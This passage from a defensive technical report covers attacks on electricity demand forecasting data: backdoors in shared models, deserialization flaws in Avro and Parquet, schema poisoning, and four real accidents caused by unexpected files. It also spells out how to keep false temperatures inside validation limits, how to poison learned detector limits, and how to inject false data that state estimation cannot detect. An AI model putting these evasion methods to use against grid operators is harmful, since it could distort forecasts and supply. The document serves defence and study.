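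Weighted averaging gives less influence to participants whose models make large errors on validation data. It largely repaired the damage from generated poisoning but did little against the load and net-demand backdoors, probably because a model that is wrong for only two hours a day still has a good overall score. Backdoors pass ordinary accuracy tests for the same reason. Larger groups helped in almost every case by diluting the attacker's contribution.

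Local retraining, in which each honest home trains the shared model further on its own clean data, removed the damage in all six cases. In most of them, the retrained model also did better than a shared model that had not been attacked, which suggests that a model shared between two homes fitted neither well. After up to 50 more passes through its own data, a home may have ended up with something close to a private model. Sievers and colleagues do not report how well a purely private model would have done, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of sharing survived.

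The defence also depends on having enough clean data. When Xiang and colleagues retrained BadTime's models on 5% of the clean training data, they removed 18% to 52% of the backdoor's effect, depending on the data set. With half of the data they removed 86% to 95%, but an operator that retrains this much repeats much of the work it paid the supplier to do.

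## Uploaded files and their schemas as a route of attack

An attacker needs only an account to send a file, whereas planting a backdoor requires write access to the training records or control of the training itself. The operator's software usually opens incoming files automatically.

The file below has hourly readings from two substations and a thermometer. It is a CSV file, which is plain text with commas between the values.

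```
time,load_a_mw,load_b_mw,temp_c
2026-07-14T14:00Z,404.0,312.0,27.5
2026-07-14T15:00Z,407.0,315.0,28.1
2026-07-14T16:00Z,411.0,318.0,28.4
2026-07-14T17:00Z,418.0,326.0,28.0
```

The operator keeps a schema for it:

| Field | Type | Unit | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| time | Date and time | UTC, the world's reference time, marked by a Z | Any full hour |
| load_a_mw | Decimal number | MW | 0 to 600 |
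| load_b_mw | Decimal number | MW | 0 to 600 |
| temp_c | Decimal number | °C | −40 to 50 |

Uploaded files and their schemas can cause harm in three ways. A file can exploit a flaw in the program that opens it and make that program run the attacker's instructions. Someone can alter the schema so that the pipeline misreads correct files. A file can also fit the schema but mean something other than what the operator assumes.

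### Files that attack the program reading them

A CSV file has no place to record types or units, so its schema has to be stored separately. Apache Avro and Apache Parquet, two free formats for storing and exchanging large tables, store the schema inside the file. A program that opens the file loads the schema first and uses it to build each record in memory.

This convenience lets the sender of a file influence how the program behaves. In the Java versions of both formats, a schema could name the classes (units of program code) that the program should use for the values, so a hostile schema could make it run code the operator never intended. Security catalogues call this weakness "deserialization of untrusted data", meaning that a program turns an untrusted file into objects in memory without first limiting what those objects can be.

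| Component | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Avro, Java software kit | 1.11.3 and earlier | 1.11.4 and 1.12.0 |
| Parquet Java, parquet-avro module | 1.15.0 and earlier, and 1.15.1 in its default settings | 1.15.2 |

NIST's *CVE-2024-47561 Detail* (2024), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the Avro flaw a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. Grigorov's *CVE-2024-47561* (2024) announced the fix on 3 October 2024 and credited the security team at Databricks, a data-processing company, with finding the flaw. Six months later, Wu's *CVE-2025-30065* (2025) announced a flaw of the same type in Parquet, which an Amazon researcher had found. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the Parquet flaw the maximum score of 10 in its *CVE-2025-30065* (2025).

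The first Parquet fix, version 1.15.1, was incomplete. It restricted schemas to classes from a list of trusted packages, but NIST's *CVE-2025-46762 Detail* explains that the default list still let malicious classes through. An operator who installed the update and changed nothing else could still be exposed. According to Apache Software Foundation's *CVE-2025-46762*, the flaw affects only programs that use the library's "specific" or "reflect" modes, which turn each record into an object of a particular Java class. The "generic" mode, which treats a record as a plain set of named fields, is not affected.

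The scores reflect the worst an attacker could do, and neither flaw has a publicly known victim among forecasters. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of the second Parquet flaw (MITRE, *CVE-2025-46762*, 2025) or the Avro flaw (OpenCVE, *CVE-2024-47561*, 2024) when it assessed them soon after they were announced.

The program that loads uploaded files into a forecasting pipeline normally has to write to the archive, so an attacker who takes it over can write there too. A company whose account lets it submit only its own readings could then change every company's readings, going back years, without using the corrections procedure or leaving a notice of the change.

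### A schema that someone has altered

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that keeps public catalogues of attack methods, calls the second kind of harm schema poisoning. Its entry *CAPEC-271* defines this as corrupting or modifying a schema "for the purpose of undermining the security of the target". The attack works only if the attacker has some access to the schema and the operator has failed to protect it. MITRE rates its likelihood as low and its typical severity as high.

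One of MITRE's examples is a change of data type, from a decimal number to a whole number. If someone made that change to a temperature field in degrees Fahrenheit and the loading program dropped the decimals, 91.7 would become 91. Readings with one decimal place would be too low by 0.45 degrees on average and never by more than 0.9. At the 2,600 MW per degree that PJM reports for its hottest days, the demand forecast would be about 1,200 MW too low, or 0.8% of a 150,000 MW peak. If the altered schema stayed in place until the next retraining, the model would learn from the truncated temperatures and some of the error would disappear.

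Other changes to the example schema would take one edit each. Swapping the names of the two load fields would assign each substation's demand to the other. Raising the upper limit from 600 to 600,000 would change no data but would disable the test that catches a load in the wrong unit.

An altered schema affects how every supplier's later files are processed, although the files themselves remain correct. Neither comparing the files with the suppliers' copies nor checking their digital signatures would reveal the change, so the operator has to compare the schema with a copy known to be good.

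An attacker can change a schema on the operator's computer, or in transit if the program fetches it over an unprotected connection. XML files, which PJM accepts from its utilities, can include the address of their own schema. If a program follows that address, the sender chooses the rules used to check the file. MITRE recommends that programs ignore the address and use a local copy of the schema or one from a trusted store.

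The low likelihood rating seems fair for a schema kept inside an operator's systems, because someone who can edit it there can often edit the records too, but it seems too low for a schema that a program downloads again each time.

### Valid files with the wrong meaning

An attacker with an ordinary account can cause the third kind of harm even if the software has no flaws. The table shows four changes to the example file that would cause it.

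| Change | First row of data afterwards | Does the schema reject it? | Effect if it gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads in kW instead of MW | 14:00Z, 404000, 312000, 27.5 | Yes, because both loads exceed 600 | Loads 1,000 times too large |
| US Eastern summer time, labelled as UTC | 10:00Z, 404.0, 312.0, 27.5 | No | Demand appears to peak four hours too early |
| The two load columns swapped | 14:00Z, 312.0, 404.0, 27.5 | No | Each substation has the other's demand, but the total is correct |
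| Every row sent twice | 14:00Z, 404.0, 312.0, 27.5 | No | A daily total doubles, or the day counts twice in training |

The schema catches the value in kilowatts only because it includes a range. A check of the data type alone would accept 404,000, which is a valid decimal number. Range checks still miss some unit errors. If a supplier reports in Fahrenheit on a winter day of 5 °C, it will send the value 41, which is within a limit of 50 °C.

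An attacker would find the time shift and the swapped columns attractive because every number in the file is a true reading. The values have the usual highs, lows and averages, and if the operator finds the problem, the sender can call it a clerical error. But the attacker has little control over the result. A four-hour error in the daily peak would soon show in the accuracy scores of a live forecast, though the same shift is harder to find in a batch of corrections to last year's records.

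### Four accidents

Four failures with published causes show what a single unexpected file can do to a large system. None of them was an attack.

**Cloudflare, November 2025.** Repeated rows, the last change in the table, brought down much of the network of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score each request to a site according to whether a person or a program sent it. The model used about 60 features, or traits of a request, which it took from a file that a database query rebuilt every five minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explained that engineers changed the permissions on that database on 18 November. The query then also returned columns from a second set of tables, which filled the file with duplicates.

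Cloudflare's software reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the new file exceeded that limit. The newer version of the software crashed and returned error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots also blocked real visitors. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated, and the engineers suspected an attack. Traffic mostly recovered about three hours after the outage began, once they had restored an earlier file.

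A test for repeated feature names, run before the file left the database, would have stopped the faulty file. The limit of 200 features also acted as a test, but the newer software crashed when the file failed it. The older version's behaviour is more worrying for a forecaster, because a demand model with broken inputs would keep producing a figure for every hour with no error message. Cloudflare has since decided to handle the files it generates itself as strictly as files from users.

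Programs can also expect different schemas. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on customers' computers and receives frequent update files. An update on 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, including those of airlines and hospitals, according to Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a mismatch between the definition of one type of update, which listed 21 input fields, and the software on customers' machines, which supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had existed since February without causing trouble, because the test files and the first live updates all had a wildcard, a condition that accepts anything, in field 21. The July update was the first with a real condition there. When the software tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of its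 list in memory and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the file because it also worked from the 21-field definition.

A file that passes validation is therefore safe only if the program that later reads it uses the same schema. CrowdStrike had not tested each new file by opening it in the real software on a test machine, with a real condition in every field. It now tests every update this way and releases updates in stages, so that a bad one reaches few machines. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that, according to the company's own analysis and an outside review, an attacker could not have exploited the bug.

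On 28 August 2023, NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over Britain, received a valid flight plan from an outside system for an aircraft flying from Los Angeles to Paris. NATS's software had to find where the route entered and left British airspace. The message contained the airline's original route and a longer version to which the European flight-planning system had added waypoints, the named points along a route. The software looked for an exit point in the longer version and accepted only one that also appeared in the original.

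The software rejected two candidate waypoints because they had been added to the original route, then reached DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original route also contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace long before it entered it, and shut itself down to avoid sending controllers false data. The backup system ran the same software, processed the same plan and shut down too. Both systems were lost about 20 seconds after the plan arrived, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

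Staff entering plans by hand could handle about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800. Each time engineers reconnected the software, it received the same plan from the front of the queue and stopped again. Automatic processing resumed after six hours. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

The missing test was a check that the program followed every rule in NATS's design document. The document described how to handle repeated waypoint codes, but the supplier inadvertently left that rule out of the program. Testing an ordinary plan with a repeated code would not have revealed the omission, because several other conditions had to be present too. The system also could not set one faulty message aside and continue with the rest. Both companies defended this design to the review panel, arguing that the software could not determine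 whether one plan or many were faulty, that later messages often amend earlier ones, and that a shutdown kept wrong data away from controllers. The review found no safety incident that resulted from the failure, which supports their argument to some extent for air traffic. A demand forecast can usually do without one supplier's file for an hour, so setting the file aside is the better choice there.

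Of the four accidents, this one is closest to an attack through an uploaded file, since any airline can submit a flight plan. An ordinary plan was very unlikely to trigger the flaw. NATS identified six conditions that had to coincide, and the software had processed more than 15 million plans without meeting them all. Someone who could study the program and write plans to trigger the flaw would have been much more likely to succeed, so years of trouble-free operation with ordinary files are weak evidence that a malicious file would be harmless.

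**English COVID-19 cases, 2020.** Records can also be lost when data is converted from one format to another. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) disclosed that 15,841 positive cases from 25 September to 2 October were missing from the daily figures. BBC News' *Excel* (2020) reported that laboratories had sent their results as CSV files without any problem, but that an automatic process then copied them into Excel templates in an old format with room for about 65,000 rows. Officials disputed that the old format was to blame but agreed that some Excel files had exceeded a size limit and had not gone through.

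No one compared the number of records sent with the number that arrived. Checking the surviving rows could not have revealed the loss, because every one of them was correct. Growth in testing had pushed the files over the limit, so the figures became least complete as infections were rising. A load archive could lose records in the same way if a file of small generators or smart meters exceeded its format's limit, and the model would then learn that demand had fallen.

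The missing records also did not reach the contact-tracing service. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, compared the affected cases with others from the same days. Tracing took six days for the affected cases and three for the others. Among non-household contacts one step further along the chain, 7.9% became infected, compared with 5.9% in the other group. The researchers found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths, although an earlier model had suggested 30% to 40% more deaths.

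### Isolation, stricter schemas and proofs

Reading files in isolation limits the harm from a hostile file even when nobody knows about the flaw it exploits. The operator opens each upload in a separate environment with no network connection, no passwords and no access to the archive. The reading program there can only write out a plain table of values. A second program, which never opens the original file, checks the table against the schema and loads it.

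An attacker who takes over the isolated reader through a hostile file controls the table it produces, but gains almost nothing, because they could have put any values in the file from the start. This holds only if the operator creates a fresh environment for each file. Otherwise, a reader taken over through one company's file could alter the next company's figures. The attacker might also break out of the isolation, but would need to find a second flaw to do so. Isolation takes some computing time and does not protect against altered schemas or misleading values.

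An upload of a few thousand hourly readings does not need Parquet, and a simpler format such as CSV removes some of the risk because a CSV file cannot name a Java class. However, the units and types are then sent separately from the data, which makes confusion more likely. Operators who need Parquet for large tables can use the generic mode, keep the library up to date, and ignore any instructions in the file's schema that go beyond field names and types.

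Version control, which records every change to a file with its author and date, is the natural defence against an altered schema. If a second person must approve each change, one stolen password is not enough to alter the schema. The validator and the loading program should both take the schema from this store, which would have prevented the kind of mismatch that crashed CrowdStrike customers' computers. A strict schema can also include the tests that were missing in the accidents. In the example file, a rule that no hour may appear twice would reject the duplicated rows, and a final line giving the number of rows would reveal missing ones. Requiring each row to name its substation and unit would make it harder to swap columns or send kilowatts by accident.

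A strict schema can also block legitimate data. If a utility adds a humidity column without notice, the schema rejects all its files until someone updates the rules. If the pipeline stops altogether at the first rejected file, any account holder could halt the forecast with one bad upload. The operator needs a place to hold rejected files, an alert to staff, and a fallback such as the last good data.

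Updating software remains necessary, but attackers and defenders are now both finding flaws faster. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown serious flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that operators should therefore stop chasing individual flaws and prove that whole classes of them are absent. Galois has an interest in this conclusion because it works in formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs to show that a program meets a specification. Galois' main point is that AI can now do much of the proof-writing that made the method too expensive for ordinary software.

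A proof that a program never makes a memory error on any input would be useful for a file reader, because an attacker can choose any input and ordinary tests cover only some. Such a proof could have caught CrowdStrike's fault, which was a memory error, but not the Avro and Parquet flaws, where the programs ran classes named in a schema without misusing memory. Ruling out those flaws would take a proof of a different property, such as that reading a file never runs code from outside a given list. The NATS software needed a proof that it followed its whole design document, including the rule for repeated waypoints, but NATS had not turned every step of that document into a formal requirement.

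A proof about the program that reads a file cannot establish that the supplier used megawatts in a field that requires them. Checking this takes tests on the values, such as a comparison with the same hour last week.

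## Checking data when it arrives

Operators check incoming data with a validation gate, a program between outside suppliers and the operators' own archives and models. It automatically tests each new batch, then accepts it, rejects it or quarantines it, that is, holds it until someone has looked at it. Utilities and software companies designed these tests to catch broken meters, drifting clocks and programming mistakes. The tests also stop clumsy tampering, but an attacker who knows the limits they set can keep every false value inside them.

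### The tests in order

Suppose a batch contains one day of hourly load readings from a substation.

| Test | What it requires | Example of a fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and type | The columns match the schema and each value has the right type | The word "error" in a load field |
| Range | Each value lies within fixed limits | 404,000 in a field that allows 0 to 600 MW |
| Rate of change | Each value is close enough to the previous one | A fall from 404 to 40.4 MW after someone misplaces a decimal point |
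| Completeness and duplicates | Each expected hour appears exactly once | 23 rows, or two rows for 14:00 |
| Agreement with history | The batch as a whole resembles earlier batches | A meter that has frozen at 404 MW all day |

The structure and type test comes before the range test because a program cannot compare a word with an upper limit. The range limits are usually wide. Synoptic Data, which supplies readings from weather stations, flags an air temperature of 150 °F or −80 °F as physically implausible. An operator in one region can set tighter limits, but those limits must still allow for record heat, when an accurate forecast matters most.

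Synoptic Data's rate test compares the difference between two consecutive readings with the largest plausible change over the time between them. A test like this would have had a good chance of catching the 5 °C jump in 12 minutes at Charles de Gaulle airport. The California Department of Water Resources' *Outlier Detection Test Best Practices* (2026) lists much the same tests for water-monitoring data, along with tests for flat lines and sudden lasting shifts.

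The history test needs a way to measure how unusual a batch is. A common one is the z-score:

z = (Q − Q̄) / σ

One check on a new batch of data computes z = (Q − Q̄)/σ, where Q is a summary of the batch, such as its average load, and Q̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that summary over the previous seven days. The batch fails if the absolute value of z is above a chosen limit, often 3.

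If the substation averages 400 MW on weekdays and 350 MW at weekends, the mean Q̄ is about 386 MW and the standard deviation σ is about 23 MW. With a limit of 3 standard deviations, a weekday average can rise to 453 MW, 13% above normal, before it fails the test. Comparing Mondays only with earlier Mondays would tighten the limit, but any public holiday that falls on a Monday might then raise an alarm.

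The operator's response to a failed test depends on the fault. It can reject a file with missing columns and ask the supplier to send it again. The operator should quarantine a batch that is readable but contains unusual values, because those values may be correct.

### How utilities check meter readings

Electricity companies have long applied such tests to customers' meter readings, because these determine bills. They call the process validation, editing and estimation. An undated rulebook from CPUC, California's utility regulator, set out the tests for companies that manage meter data in the state's market. The Utility Regulator's *Retail Market Procedure NI 15a* (2012) did the same for remotely read half-hourly meters in Northern Ireland.

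| Check | California | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Meter clock | Within 3 minutes of the correct time | Within 2 minutes |
| Number of readings | Equal to the number expected | Equal to the number expected |
| Sum of the readings against the meter's running total | Differs by no more than twice the meter's multiplier | Staff investigate if the gap exceeds both the multiplier and 2% |
| Spike | The day's highest reading is at most 2.8 times the third highest | No such test |
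| Monthly use | Daily average within 50% of the same month last year | No such test |
| Gap of up to 2 hours | Straight line between the readings on either side | Second meter if there is one, otherwise a straight line |
| Longer gap | Average of nearby comparable days | Second meter if there is one, otherwise the average of three similar periods |

The multiplier converts a large customer's scaled-down meter readings to real quantities. Northern Ireland's procedure also flags a customer who has more than 20 zero readings but doesn't normally have any. Australia's market operator, AEMO, has comparable rules, and its *Metrology Procedure* (2020) contains separate checks for sites with a second meter.

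In California, a meter reading that failed a test could still be valid. Staff could reread the meter, look for a similar pattern on similar days or ask the customer. If they found a good explanation, they marked the reading "verified". Otherwise they replaced it and marked the replacement "estimated". They had to record which tests each reading failed and how they calculated any replacement.

The comparison with the running total is the strongest of these tests against tampering. It would catch a 5% increase in every hourly reading if the total were left unchanged, even though that increase is far inside the 50% limit on monthly use. But it checks only the sum, so an intruder in the data company's systems could move 100 kWh from a factory's 18:00 reading to its 03:00 reading and the total would still match. Changing one factory's readings would hardly affect a regional forecast, but the same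 change across thousands of customers would make a model trained on these readings forecast a lower evening peak.

The spike test also has a gap, because it compares the day's highest reading with the third highest. A day with three equal spikes has a ratio of 1 and passes. This is sensible for billing, because busy factories often produce such spikes and transmission faults rarely do.

California also allowed looser limits for customers with irregular use. A data company could loosen them after three months of failed tests if it had confirmed that the readings were real, or when the customer's electricity supplier said the customer's use was irregular. Dishonest staff at the supplier could try the second route to get more room for false readings.

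### Three systems for machine-learning data

Technology companies have the same problem with far more data. A forecaster with a few hundred columns can write each rule by hand, but a company with tens of thousands of columns needs software that proposes the rules.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google system that derives a schema from the training data, with the type of each column, whether values may be missing, and loose bounds. The system checks each new batch against the schema and alerts engineers to departures. It also compares batches with each other. For a column of categories, it finds the category whose share has changed most and raises an alarm if the change exceeds a limit. Engineers can easily understand and adjust this limit because it is expressed as a change in share.

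Amazon's Deequ lets engineers write what Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, call "unit tests" for data. In programming, unit tests are small automatic checks that code does what its author intended. A Deequ user might declare that a column has no missing values, that no customer appears twice, or that each start time precedes its end time. In one example, the software issues a warning if the number of new rows is more than three standard deviations from its past average, and an error if it is more than four. A failed check can stop the pipeline before any model trains on the data.

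Deequ can also suggest rules from a sample. Schelter and colleagues gave it a random tenth of a data set on 5,180 Twitter users and tested its suggestions on the rest. Most held for every row. A suggested list of permitted languages covered only 99.1% of the remaining rows, because rarer languages were missing from the sample. Another suggestion, that no two users had the same number of posts, held for only 64% of values. A model that uses column names to predict whether values should be unique gave that rule a probability of 2%, so Deequ dropped it.

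Limits that Deequ suggested from a mild summer's load records would likewise flag the first heatwave, so its developers expect a person to review each suggestion. The paper reports Deequ's speed and how well its suggested rules hold, but not its detection or false-alarm rates.

Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, did measure how useful the alarms were. They worked on two recommendation systems at Meta, each with more than 20,000 columns, where engineers had abandoned an earlier tool because they had to adjust its limits by hand. They found schema tests "necessary but not sufficient", since pipelines that already had them still suffered many data faults. Their method, GATE, works in four steps:

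1. Reduce each day's data to six statistics per column, such as the average and the share of values present.
2. Turn each statistic into a z-score against the previous week.
3. Group the columns that tend to move together, and average the scores within each group.
4. Compare the day with the most similar good days in the past, and raise an alarm if even those are far from it.

Grouping columns prevents one fault from setting off hundreds of alarms and helps engineers find the cause. When one model had performed poorly for several days, GATE's most unusual group consisted largely of audio columns, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

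Shankar and colleagues set each method to catch 90% of bad days and then compared precision, the share of alarms that were real. GATE's precision was 2.9 times that of an existing method on one data set and 1.3 times on the other. For example, in a month with 10 bad days, a method that catches nine of them with 50% precision also raises nine false alarms, and each false alarm can delay a safe retraining.

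Each data set covered only about 30 days. By the strictest definition, the first had about five bad days, so a check had to catch all five to reach 90%, and one difficult day could change the result a lot. The definition matters even more for security. A day counted as bad if the model's predictions became noticeably worse or users' clicks fell sharply. Data that planted a backdoor without reducing ordinary accuracy would therefore count as good, and an alarm about it would count as false.

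### How many alarms staff can handle

A small false-alarm rate can still swamp an operator. With 10,000 hourly series, a gate tests 240,000 readings a day. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff receive

10,000 × 24 × 0.001 = 240 false alarms a day.

If a day's incoming data sets off 240 false alarms, reviewing them at five minutes each takes 20 hours. If an attacker also altered ten readings that day and the checks caught them all, only 10 of the 250 alarms, or 4%, would be real. Staff who find nothing wrong in 24 of every 25 alarms will probably give the next one less attention.

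Wider limits reduce the number of false alarms. If readings followed a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations would raise about 650 false alarms a day on those series, and a limit of four about 15. Real loads have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the true numbers would be higher. But wider limits also let an attacker change readings by more without raising an alarm. The California Department of Water Resources describes the same trade-off between missing bad data and flagging good data.

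Grouping alarms, as GATE does, helps because a cold front can push hundreds of temperature series past their limits in the same hour. It also helps to let people who know the instruments adjust the limits. Bobra's *Developing trustworthy monitoring data* describes a tool that has nine tests for water data and lets users rerun a test with different settings. The basic tests can run unattended, but some of the statistical ones benefit from an expert's supervision.

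### A false temperature that passes

Suppose the true forecast for a summer afternoon peaks at 86 °F and someone with access to the feed changes the peak to 90 °F. A careful attacker also adjusts the temperatures for the surrounding hours.

| Hour | True forecast | Altered forecast | Hourly change, true | Hourly change, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 82 °F | 82 °F | – | – |
| 13:00 | 84 °F | 85 °F | +2 | +3 |
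| 14:00 | 85 °F | 87 °F | +1 | +2 |
| 15:00 | 86 °F | 90 °F | +1 | +3 |
| 16:00 | 86 °F | 89 °F | 0 | −1 |
| 17:00 | 85 °F | 86 °F | −1 | −3 |
| 18:00 | 83 °F | 83 °F | −2 | −3 |

A false temperature peak of 90 °F can pass basic checks on arriving data. Every value is a number, so the data pass the type test. They also pass the range test, because 90 °F is an ordinary summer temperature. The temperature never changes by more than 3 °F in an hour, and changes of that size occur on many clear days. Each hour appears exactly once. If afternoons at this time of year average 86 °F with a standard deviation of 5 °F, the false peak has a z-score of 0.8, which is too low for a typical outlier test to flag.

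The effect on the demand forecast could still be large. On PJM's hottest days, an extra 4 °F would add 10,400 MW, or about 7% of the peak. Altering the data from one of three equally weighted vendors would add about 3,500 MW. An attacker who wanted a shortage would instead change a true 90 °F to 86 °F, which would pass just as easily.

These tests work on accidents because a unit mix-up or a broken sensor can produce values far outside any sensible range. An attacker can choose the largest change that passes. The limits are often easy to find out, since regulators publish some of them and an account holder can learn others by seeing which files the gate sends back. A detection rate measured on programming errors is therefore a poor guide to how many deliberate changes a test will catch. More sophisticated statistics do not remove the problem. The GenCast researchers, for example, kept their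 changes small enough that a statistical noise test missed almost all of them.

Limits on incoming data reduce the possible damage because they force the attacker to make small changes. But in the Swiss experiment, changes of no more than 4 °F caused large forecast errors. An operator that tightened its limits enough to exclude such changes would also reject many genuine temperature forecasts. Only information from outside the feed, such as another supplier's forecast for the same hour, can distinguish tampered forecasts from genuine ones.

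### When the limits come from poisoned data

Many checks learn their limits from past records, as the history test does. An attacker who can alter those records can first widen the limits and then send larger false values. *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh, 2022) tests this on a detector for falsified smart-meter readings, using data from 200 homes.

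The detector tracks the ratio of the harmonic mean to the arithmetic mean of homes' power readings. If two homes each use 1 kW, both means are 1 kW and the ratio is 1. If one home then reports 0.5 kW, the arithmetic mean is 0.75 kW and the harmonic mean (two divided by the sum of 1/1 and 1/0.5) is 0.67 kW, so the ratio falls to 0.89. Homes in one area tend to use more or less power together, so the ratio stays fairly steady over the year, but false readings from some of the meters disturb it. The detector learns from two years of data how far the ratio normally strays and raises an alarm when it strays further.

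The researchers lowered the readings of 20% to 70% of the meters from April to June 2014, by an average of 50 to 300 watts each. This widened the limits in both directions. The lower limit fell because the ratio had fallen. The upper limit rose because the detector's expected value for each day is an average over the training years. The false 2014 readings lowered that average, so the genuine 2015 readings looked too high, and the detector learned to accept high values too. After a single campaign of low readings, an attacker could send readings that were too low or too high without setting off an alarm.

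Bhattacharjee and colleagues then changed how the detector learns its limits, using formulas that give extreme values less influence. The Cauchy loss, under which a record's influence shrinks once it is far enough from the rest, best limited the harm from later attacks but raised more false alarms. With no poisoning, the detector using this loss raised a false alarm about every 45 days, while the ordinary formulas raised at most one in the whole test. An operator with 1,000 such neighbourhoods would receive about 22 false alarms a day instead of fewer than three. The researchers point out that poisoning is rare and that a utility should weigh the protection against the extra false alarms.

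The attack needed control of at least 40 of the 200 meters for three months, which would be hard for a thief but not for someone inside the company that collects the readings. An operator can make such an attack harder by logging every limit the gate learns and having a person approve any limit that widens sharply. This review would have had a good chance of catching the attack, because both limits moved at once.

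Some detectors adapt to false data without retraining. They forecast the next reading from the most recent ones and raise an alarm when the reading that arrives is far from the forecast. Madabhushi and Dewri (2024), in *Characterizing Prediction Model Responses to Attack Inputs*, studied five neural networks that forecast the electricity use of 114 apartments from the previous 60 minutes. They modelled an attacker who switches on real appliances, but a falsified series of the same shape would give the network the same inputs. Once the attack has lasted an hour, all 60 inputs come from the attack, and a flexible network begins to forecast the raised level as normal. A gradual increase gives the network time to adjust.

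The networks differed in how readily they adapted. One that combined an LSTM with convolution, which looks for short patterns, did not easily adapt to certain attacks. Madabhushi and Dewri conclude that forecast accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a detector's network, because adapting to new data makes a network accurate but can also lead it to accept an attack.

### Replacement values that an attacker can provoke

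A forecast usually has to run even when the check rejects its inputs, so the check substitutes another value. An attacker who can cause a rejection, by sending one absurd reading or by blocking the connection, can therefore feed the forecast a false value without having to invent a plausible one. If the operator uses a published rule to choose the substitute, the attacker can calculate that value in advance.

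Suppose an operator applies the meter rules to regional demand and loses the 17:00 and 18:00 readings on a hot day.

| Hour | True demand | Straight-line replacement | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | 9,000 MW | – | – |
| 17:00 | 9,400 MW | 9,033 MW | 367 MW |
| 18:00 | 9,500 MW | 9,067 MW | 433 MW |
| 19:00 | 9,100 MW | – | – |

Filling a gap in demand data with a straight line removes any peak that fell within the gap. Longer gaps, which are filled with the average of recent comparable days, can produce larger errors. If the three most recent comparable afternoons were mild and averaged 8,000 MW, the replacement for a 9,500 MW hour would be 1,500 MW, or 16%, too low. A model that uses recent demand to forecast the next day would then start from that low figure. For a weather feed, the usual replacement is the last good forecast, which may have been issued before a heatwave appeared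 in the outlook.

An attacker who blocks data has to choose the right day, since a replacement does little harm when today resembles last week. Blocking also leaves an obvious trace, unlike the 4 °F change, and a dispatcher who knows that a figure is a replacement can rely on another source or schedule more reserve. If the gate fills gaps without marking them, neither the model nor the staff can distinguish the replacement from any other number.

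The same risk affects training records, but more slowly. California's rules did not allow staff to calculate one estimated reading from another, which stops errors from building on each other. A forecaster can also leave estimated readings out of training. But if an attacker provokes rejections mainly on the hottest days, the model learns from an archive with few hot days, although no record in it is false. It is better to recover the true values. California's rules let staff reread a meter after some failed tests, which works if the attacker altered or blocked the readings on their way to the operator and did not tamper with the meter itself.

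## Comparing readings with physics and with independent sources

Besides testing each series against its own past, grid operators have long checked their meters against one another, because the readings are physically related. For example, the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it, apart from small losses.

### Readings that cannot all be true

State estimation is the calculation that tells a control centre the condition of its grid from imperfect meters. The operator installs more meters than it strictly needs, and a program finds the set of flows and voltages that best fits all the readings. Staff use the result to work out what would happen if a line or power station failed. In a simplified version that engineers call the DC model, the readings obey

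z = Hx + e

Here z lists the meter readings and e lists the meter errors. The state, x, is the small set of quantities from which all the others can be calculated. H is a table of numbers that gives what each meter should read in any state. The operator derives H from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

Suppose a substation supplies two feeders, the lines that carry power towards customers. Meters on the feeders read 40 and 60 MW, and a third meter reads their total, 100 MW. The state is the pair of feeder flows, and the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). There are three readings for two unknowns, so one reading is redundant.

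| Tampering | Readings (MW) | Best fit (MW) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 60, 100 | 40, 60, 100 | 0 |
| Feeder 1 raised by 10 | 50, 60, 100 | 46.7, 56.7, 103.3 | 5.8 MW |
| Feeder 1 and total raised by 10 | 50, 60, 110 | 50, 60, 110 | 0 |
| Feeder 1 raised by 10, feeder 2 lowered by 10 | 50, 50, 100 | 50, 50, 100 | 0 |

In the second row, the feeders add up to 110 MW but the total reads 100 MW. If the meters are equally accurate, least squares splits the 10 MW discrepancy equally among the three readings, so each differs from its best-fit value by 3.33 MW. The residual is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, √(3 × 3.33²), or about 5.8 MW.

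The operator raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold. If each meter typically errs by 1 MW and the operator accepts a false alarm in 1% of runs, the threshold here is about 2.6 MW. The test would catch the 10 MW change but could miss a change of up to about 4.5 MW on a single meter. It also cannot identify the wrong meter, because all three miss by the same amount. Another meter on feeder 1 would make it possible to identify which one is wrong.

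### False data that fit the equations

The last two rows of the table are examples of a general weakness. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that a set of changes *a* passes the residual test whenever a = Hc, where c is any error the attacker wants to put into the estimated state. The false readings are z + Hc, and the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, so the new residual is

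z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

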